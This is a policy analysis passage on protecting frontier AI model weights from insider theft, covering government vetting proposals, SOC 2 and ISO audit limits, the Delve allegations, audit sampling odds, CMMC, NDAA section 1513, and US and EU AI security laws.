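The mildest proposals would only give developers advice. Jackson's (2026) amendment to the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have the Pentagon write non-binding guidance on vetting and access for its AI contractors. Under a Senate bill described by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the NSA would recommend ways to reduce insider threats, including vetting.

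Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand went further in September 2026 with S. 5601. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, the bill would apply to companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and have either spent $1 billion on AI research in three years or used a model from a company that has. They would have to report how they vet staff and protect weights, and recertify the information every 90 days. As described, the bill sets no minimum standard for vetting, so a company that bought only basic commercial checks could comply by reporting that.

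Just Security proposes that the government keep any sensitive intelligence about a recruit and send the developer only a recommendation, which could deal with the problem Lyons raised. Congress could also override the parts of state law that get in the way, for a defined set of sensitive jobs.

Under this plan, the depth of vetting would depend on what each person can reach. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether a model can help make weapons, would also answer questions about foreign contacts. The few who can move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, under standards adapted from the clearance guidelines.

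Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways to govern AI security in the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, drawing on seven existing schemes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. They expect compulsory standards enforced by the government to bring the most security and the heaviest burden. They expect voluntary cooperation, which includes wider access to government vetting, to bring the least of both. These ratings are judgements based on case studies and interviews, since nobody has tried the options on AI developers.

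### Objections and replies

The average wait for a Top Secret clearance in 2026 is 243 days, so an engineer who applies could expect a decision in about eight months. The clearance agency says that AI is cutting some of its work from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official described software that makes very small decisions and then passes them to a person. The agency's averages don't yet show an improvement on that scale.

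Few people would need the deepest checks. RAND's proposed limits on access to the weights add up to 170 people at each developer. Five developers at that limit would have 850 people to vet, less than 0.1% of the contractor employees already enrolled in continuous vetting. Administrators and cloud staff would add to the total, but the number of people alone would not make the plan unworkable. Developers would still have to find other work for people waiting to be vetted.

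Vetting may lead talented researchers who expect suspicion to work elsewhere, and China recruits actively. Supporters answer that vetting could let foreign staff keep their jobs by replacing a ban on foreigners with individual decisions. Just Security cites a provision in arms export rules under which nationality alone doesn't exclude someone. In certain cases, the employer instead checks for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with their nationals.

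This is fairer than a ban, but it would still burden immigrants from the countries in question most. A researcher who grew up in Shanghai and calls her parents every Sunday has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. An adjudicator would have to distinguish her from someone who secretly advises a Chinese company for pay. That takes time and skill, and an agency in a hurry might reject both applicants.

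Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, has called the lack of federal oversight of AI companies and their foreign employees a national security threat. *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn* (Casiano, 2026) reported her group's concerns after an arrest at OpenAI. Mint also mentions the conviction of a former Google engineer whose thefts were meant to benefit China.

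These cases show that insiders are a danger, but not that foreign employees are more likely to steal. Showing that would require comparing theft rates among foreign staff and citizens in similar jobs, and nobody has published those figures. Vetting everyone with the same access, regardless of citizenship, would avoid the question and reduce the legal risk. If Congress wanted developers to treat citizens differently, it would have to say so in law, because voluntary guidance probably wouldn't count as a legal requirement that excuses discrimination.

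If officials decide who may work on a model, they can pressure its developer, for example by delaying vetting for a company that has annoyed them or failing an employee for her politics. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised the June order, saying the government had used its power selectively against a company it disliked, with no published criteria. Earlier in 2026, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

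Published standards, deadlines and an appeal to someone outside the vetting agency would reduce this danger. Leaving the final decision to the company would also help, but few companies would ignore a government warning about an engineer, especially if they were not allowed to see the evidence. The recommendation would often settle the matter, and the engineer might never learn why she lost the job. An appeal would do little for her unless someone independent could read the secret evidence.

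Government vetting could create false assurance if a developer advertised that its staff had been vetted and then neglected the rest of its security. Vetting by the government would improve only the vetting records, not the access list or the access gate. Supporters can fairly reply that no single control does everything. Just Security proposes combining vetting with training, limits on access, and a log of employees' prompts to internal models and the outputs.

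Government help with vetting is easiest to justify for the small group who can copy weights, because the government can search for ties to a foreign intelligence service much better than their employers can. It is much harder to justify for a developer's whole workforce, because the expense and the potential for abuse would grow faster than the protection.

### Companies that work in both settings

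Several companies already operate under both systems. In 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI developers. In May 2026, it announced new agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX but not Anthropic, according to The Vanguard USA.

These companies can sponsor clearances for employees whose government work requires classified information, but not for an engineer merely because she looks after the weights of a commercial model. Two colleagues could therefore have similar access to equally valuable files, even though one went through a Top Secret investigation and the other through a vendor's week-long check.

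If a developer keeps the same model weights on a classified network and on its commercial servers, a thief would target the commercial copy, because only cleared people may be able to reach the classified one.

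## Auditors, certificates and legal duties

An outsider who asks how well a developer protects its commercial servers will usually get an auditor's report or a certificate. Either can be good evidence, but the company normally chooses which systems the auditor examines, and these may not include the systems that hold the weights.

### What SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates cover

Licensed American accountants write System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports under standards set by their professional body, the AICPA. A supplier's customers learn from these reports whether its controls are suitably designed and work effectively, according to Journal of Accountancy (2026). A SOC 2 report always covers security, and the supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of its processing.

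In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of a company's controls on a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months. Suppose a company requires people to complete security training before they get access. A Type I auditor would look at the rule and the process for applying it. A Type II auditor would also pick some of the people who got access during the period and check that each had finished the training first.

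Under the AICPA's general criteria, a company should employ competent people, authorise users before giving them access and remove access they no longer need. The criteria do not prescribe a particular background check or course, so the company writes its own controls to meet them, and the auditor tests those controls. If a control requires new employees to complete a background check within 30 days, the company meets it even if an engineer could open the weights on her second day and did not pass the check until day 29.

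The company's managers also write the description of the system that the report covers. An AI developer would naturally commission a report on the service its customers pay for, and could leave out the research servers where engineers train the next model. It can also exclude its cloud provider, and then the auditor's opinion doesn't cover the provider's staff. A Type II report lists the tests and any failures, but the opinion can still be favourable if the auditor considers the failures minor. Someone who reads only the opinion may therefore miss a failure such as a contractor whose access nobody removed.

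ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body audits the company, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, and visits every year in between. The current edition has an annex of 93 controls. One control is to screen people before they join and on a continuing basis, in proportion to the sensitivity of what they will handle. Others cover security training and access rights. A company may leave out a control if it gives its reasons in a document called the statement of applicability. The company also sets the scope of the certification, which the certificate summarises in a line or two.

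| Document | What it shows about screening, training and access | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | The company had designed controls, if its description includes them | One date |
| SOC 2 Type II | The people the auditor sampled went through the controls, apart from the failures he lists | Usually 3 to 12 months |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The company has a working system for choosing, running and reviewing its controls | 3 years, with yearly visits |

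Even if the audit covers the weights, the auditor may have no suitable standard to test against. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures that RAND recommends for protecting weights with five widely used sets of security controls. They found several measures that no formal standard covered in detail, including monitoring how people interact with the weights and running software that repeatedly tries to extract them. An auditor could therefore complete an ordinary checklist without anyone trying to take the weights.

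### The allegations against Delve

In early 2026, an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver accused Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies get through security audits, of fraud. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that DeepDelver is a former Delve client who alleges that the company generated fake compliance reports and used supposedly American auditors that were fronts for foreign certification mills. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes allegations that audit conclusions existed before the observation period had ended, and that controls were marked effective although evidence was missing for access reviews, logging or incident response tests.

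Delve denies the allegations. It says it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The Tech reports that Delve's founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" that relied on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". The removal does not show that the allegations are true.

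Delve's reply raises the fair question of what the independent auditor did for any such report. A template for an access review is harmless if a manager replaces its contents with her own decisions. An auditor who checks only that the company has a completed form can't tell whether she did. He would have to ask her about a few of the decisions or look for permissions she removed.

Auditors' own work is subject to some checks. Accounting firms in the AICPA's programme must have another firm review their work every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A firm could still issue many poor reports between reviews. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA has given these reviewers guidance on SOC 2 as the number of engagements grows. The AICPA has also proposed changes to the criteria, according to Journal of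 Accountancy.

Commercial pressure is one reason audits can be weak. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warns that accountants who take referrals from software platforms may compromise their independence if they accept unrealistic deadlines, or if the platform promises clients a favourable result. A start-up that needs a SOC report to close a sale has little reason to look for a stricter auditor.

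Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a law firm's commentary, says practices like those alleged are probably not the norm, though nobody can tell how widespread they are. It advises customers to ask what was in scope, when the testing took place, what has changed since, and who the auditor was. Someone concerned about weights could also ask whether the system description includes every place the company stores them, including backups, because even a good audit would not cover a location left out of it.

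### What a sample of 25 can miss

Auditors rarely check every record. The company in the earlier reconciliation example has 200 approved people, and nobody can confirm the vetting of four of them. Suppose an auditor picks 25 of the 200 at random and asks for the original report on each.

The first of the four bad records escapes if it is among the 175 that he doesn't pick, a chance of 175 in 200. If it does escape, 174 of the other 199 places are still outside the sample, and so on. The chance that he misses all four is

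(175 × 174 × 173 × 172) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 58%

He is therefore more likely than not to report that he found no exceptions, and he would be telling the truth.

For a large population there is a simpler rule. If a proportion p of the records are bad and the auditor picks n of them at random, the chance of missing every bad one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2% and n is 25, this gives 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. The exact figure for the list of 200 is slightly lower because the auditor never picks the same person twice.

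Auditors commonly sample around 25 records when a control operates often. If a tenth of the records were bad, a sample of 25 would include at least one bad record about 93% of the time. That is enough to detect a process that fails routinely, but not to support a claim that allows no exceptions.

| People sampled out of 200 | Chance of missing all 4 bad records | Chance of missing a single bad record |
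|---|---|---|
| 25 | 58% | 88% |
| 50 | 31% | 75% |
| 100 | 6% | 50% |
| 150 | 0.4% | 25% |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

The auditor would need to check 105 people to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four bad records. If only one record were bad, he would need to check 190. He might as well check all 200, which would take 50 hours at 15 minutes each.

An auditor who samples from the approved list cannot find the 42 accounts in the example that matched nobody on it, however large the sample. A random sample of 25 from all 230 accounts with access would miss all 42 only about 0.5% of the time. Sampling from all accounts with access therefore helps far more than taking a bigger sample from the approved list. The auditor should extract the list of accounts from the system personally, or watch someone do it.

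Software can compare all 230 accounts with the vetting vendor's records in seconds. If the vendor has no report on the four people, the software will flag all four, but it can't detect a false report or a borrowed identity. A sensible audit would use software to check every account for missing or expired records, then have a person investigate a random sample in depth.

The auditor also has to check the software, because a query that drops accounts it can't match to a person would never report them as exceptions. He can test for this with a dummy account that matches nobody.

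### From self-assessment to government assessment

The Pentagon has a more formal scheme for its suppliers, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). A contract specifies the level a company must reach, and more sensitive information requires more independent evidence.

| Level | Number of requirements | Who assesses the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1, for basic contract information | 15 | The company itself, every year |
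| 2, for less sensitive controlled information | 110 | The company itself, every three years |
| 2, for most controlled information | 110 | An accredited private assessor, every three years |
| 3, for controlled information that the most capable attackers want | The same 110 and 24 more | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years, after a private assessor has certified level 2 |

At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. "Controlled" information is sensitive but unclassified, so none of this replaces a security clearance.

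The 110 requirements come from NIST and include screening people before they get access to systems that hold controlled information, training them to recognise signs of an insider threat, and protecting systems when someone leaves or changes jobs. Companies that miss some requirements can get a conditional certificate if they score at least 88 out of 110 and fix the rest within 180 days. They can postpone insider-threat training this way but not screening, which carries too much weight in the scoring. The screening requirement does not specify how thorough the check must be, so a basic commercial check might satisfy it.

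The Pentagon is introducing the scheme in four phases. The first began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. The second was scheduled for 10 November 2026, when contracts would start to require private assessors at level 2. Level 3 requirements follow a year later, and the scheme applies in full from November 2028.

The main argument for outside assessors is that companies had assessed themselves badly. Mitch and colleagues describe a 2019 audit that found a sample of contractors did not consistently implement the controls the Pentagon required. Some lacked multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and some protected controlled information poorly. These findings contributed to the switch to independent assessment.

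A company's assessment of its own security can be very wrong. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 on the Pentagon's scale, which runs from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the correct score was −142, but it did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had misled the government about its security. Errors of 246 points are probably rare, and cases reach prosecutors because they are bad, so we can't use this one to estimate how far off a typical self-score is.

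Health care provides broader evidence. Mitch and colleagues report that the US health department at first relied largely on hospitals, insurers and related companies to assess their own compliance with HIPAA, the health privacy law. When it began auditing a sample of them on its own initiative, it found widespread failures, including a lack of basic safeguards. This is good evidence against relying on self-assessment, but weaker evidence that private assessors do better, because neither case compares similar companies under self-assessment and private assessment.

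CMMC applies to systems that handle the Pentagon's information, so it would not normally cover the weights of a commercial model. A developer that keeps its weights on other systems could hold a valid certificate without any assessor having looked at them.

### What section 1513 adds

Congress addressed this gap in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly defence policy law, which took effect in December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and then make contractors follow it. The framework covers a system's model weights, source code, training data and methods. It applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such a system under an agreement with the Pentagon.

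The framework must, as far as possible, build on NIST's publications and existing schemes such as CMMC. Its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's own networks for intelligence and military work. These terms are much stricter than those of an ordinary commercial audit.

The text is less clear about a developer's own staff. The framework must cover insider threats, but the clause requiring this refers to "the workforce of the Department of Defense". The text also lists training in AI security, without specifying who must take it. The Pentagon could still extend vetting and training duties to contractors, because the framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security and the list of topics is not exhaustive. A developer could argue in the consultation that Congress did not ask for this.

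The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits of its requirements against how much they would slow AI development, and tailor them to the work each company does. Tailoring could spare a company that only hosts a small model from rules written for the largest developers. A developer that dislikes a vetting requirement can also cite these duties to argue for weakening it.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring calculates in a client note, *CMMC for AI?* (2026), that the Pentagon owed Congress a progress update by 16 June 2026. The update goes to the defence committees, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The firm also notes that CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defence act and took years to complete, so a comparable delay would leave developers without binding rules under section 1513 until the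 early 2030s.

Two other sections of the act overlap with section 1513. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1512 requires a security policy for AI that the Pentagon itself uses, and section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states. The guidance could help developers without Pentagon contracts, but section 1513 would not oblige them to follow it.

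### What binds AI developers

Laws written specifically for AI developers mostly require them to have a security plan, and some require them to publish it. These laws contain much less about checking that the plan works.

| Measure | Duty on insiders | Duty on security training | Outside check of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Adequate security under the Act; background checks under the Code, or an equivalent measure | Training to recognise and report insider threats, or an equivalent measure | The Code includes outside security reviews among its measures |
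| California's SB 53 | Publish an approach to protecting unreleased weights from internal and external parties | None specified | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | None specified | None required |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Promise of internal controls, with no published vetting standard | None among the published milestones | Promise to hire an outside auditor for model safety |

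The EU text is the most specific. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure that holds them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet this duty. Under the code, a company's security must address insiders as well as other attackers. Its measures include background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably get access to unreleased weights, or who can reach the systems that control access.

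The Code's wording covers administrators whom an approved list might leave out. But a company may use a different measure that achieves the same objective, and the Code does not specify how thorough a background check must be.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show in another way that it does. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies send their detailed security information to the EU's AI Office, so the public may never learn how many people can reach the weights.

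California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". It must also describe its approach to using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A developer can comply without having an outsider test its access controls.

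SB 53 gives published statements some legal force. A developer must follow its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company therefore risks a penalty if it claims in its framework that only vetted staff can reach the weights but knows that 20 unvetted administrators can too. A vaguer framework would avoid this risk, so companies have a reason to promise less.

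The law also protects certain employees who report violations. This protection may be useful because employees are among the few people who would know if a published rule had unpublished exceptions.

SB 53 counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to tell the state about a stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone. Developers have 15 days to report most critical incidents under the law. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, allows 72 hours. In other states' measures, such as Illinois' SB 315, the most relevant provision would be one requiring an independent party to test a developer's access controls.

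Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026. It is not a law, and nobody can enforce it in court. Its auditors could examine access to the weights if the companies hired them to do so, but an auditor hired only to monitor how models behave would have no reason to ask who can copy them. The company statements that earlier evidence did not confirm may therefore remain unconfirmed even after every signatory has hired its auditor.

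### Four ways to govern AI security

The first three of the four approaches that Mitch and colleagues compared are compliance regimes, which set requirements and check whether companies meet them.

The strictest option is a set of government standards that Congress would make compulsory. An institute in the Commerce Department would sort developers into three tiers by the computing power used to train their models. Developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would have to defend against attacks by nation-states. Inspectors would visit, interview staff and compare the security plan with what people do, and government hackers would try to break in. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and employees could report violations in confidence.

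Fines in this model would start at $100,000 for moderate violations, such as gaps in documentation. Fines for the most serious violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day until the company fixed the problem, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the cap would be $400 million, which the fine would reach after 78 days. The institute could also halt training or deployment.

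This approach covers every developer of high-risk models, including those that would rather not take part. It would also give inspectors a right to see the list of accounts, which no voluntary scheme can guarantee. But the cost might put smaller companies at a disadvantage, and the government may not have the experts it would need. Companies that resent the rules may do only what the checklist requires. Computing power is also an imperfect guide to risk, since a model trained more efficiently could be just as dangerous yet fall into a lower tier.

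Under the second approach, the government would authorise developers whose models federal agencies use. This would extend FedRAMP, the existing programme for approving cloud services, and the White House could start it without a new law. A developer would choose an accredited private assessor, submit a security plan, and get an authorisation lasting perhaps two years. A developer that failed to fix a problem could lose the right to sell to agencies.

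This could begin sooner and would burden only companies that wanted the business. But even a company with very dangerous models could avoid the rules by giving up the business, and strict rules might lead others to do the same. The developer would also choose its own assessor. Accreditation should exclude the worst assessors, but one who hopes for a second contract may still hesitate to write a damaging report.

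An industry consortium would run the third model. Companies that joined would accept binding standards, outside audits and a public register of certified AI models. Separate committees would accredit auditors and settle disputes. The people writing the standards would understand the technology and could update the standards quickly, and companies might comply more willingly with rules they had helped to write.

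Mitch and colleagues think an AI industry consortium would have to keep its requirements fairly lenient to attract members, and would have little power over companies that didn't join. They point to industry-led schemes for the electricity grid and payment cards, which still rely on government-authorised powers for enforcement. An AI consortium would have no such backing. Its main punishment would be bad publicity, so its members would have to be willing to embarrass one another.

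The fourth model relies on voluntary cooperation. The government would help to develop standards, share intelligence, test companies' defences and assist with vetting, perhaps along the lines of its existing screening of transport workers. This would impose no new duties on companies and could give them help they can't buy elsewhere. But each company could choose which help to accept, so a developer could take a briefing on foreign spies and still refuse to let anyone count its privileged accounts.

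Whichever approach policymakers choose, someone will have to decide how to audit an AI developer. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among priorities for AI security. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendation. Independent reviewers who knew about the conflict examined the paper before publication. An agreed method still seems necessary, because without one, an auditor might sample 25 names from the approved list while another traced every account on the system.

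Frontier AI is easier to inspect than most regulated industries because it has very few companies. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, so the health department can't routinely visit them and has to rely on complaints, breach reports and occasional audits. A regulator with a few dozen capable staff could visit every leading AI developer each year and check everyone who can reach its weights.
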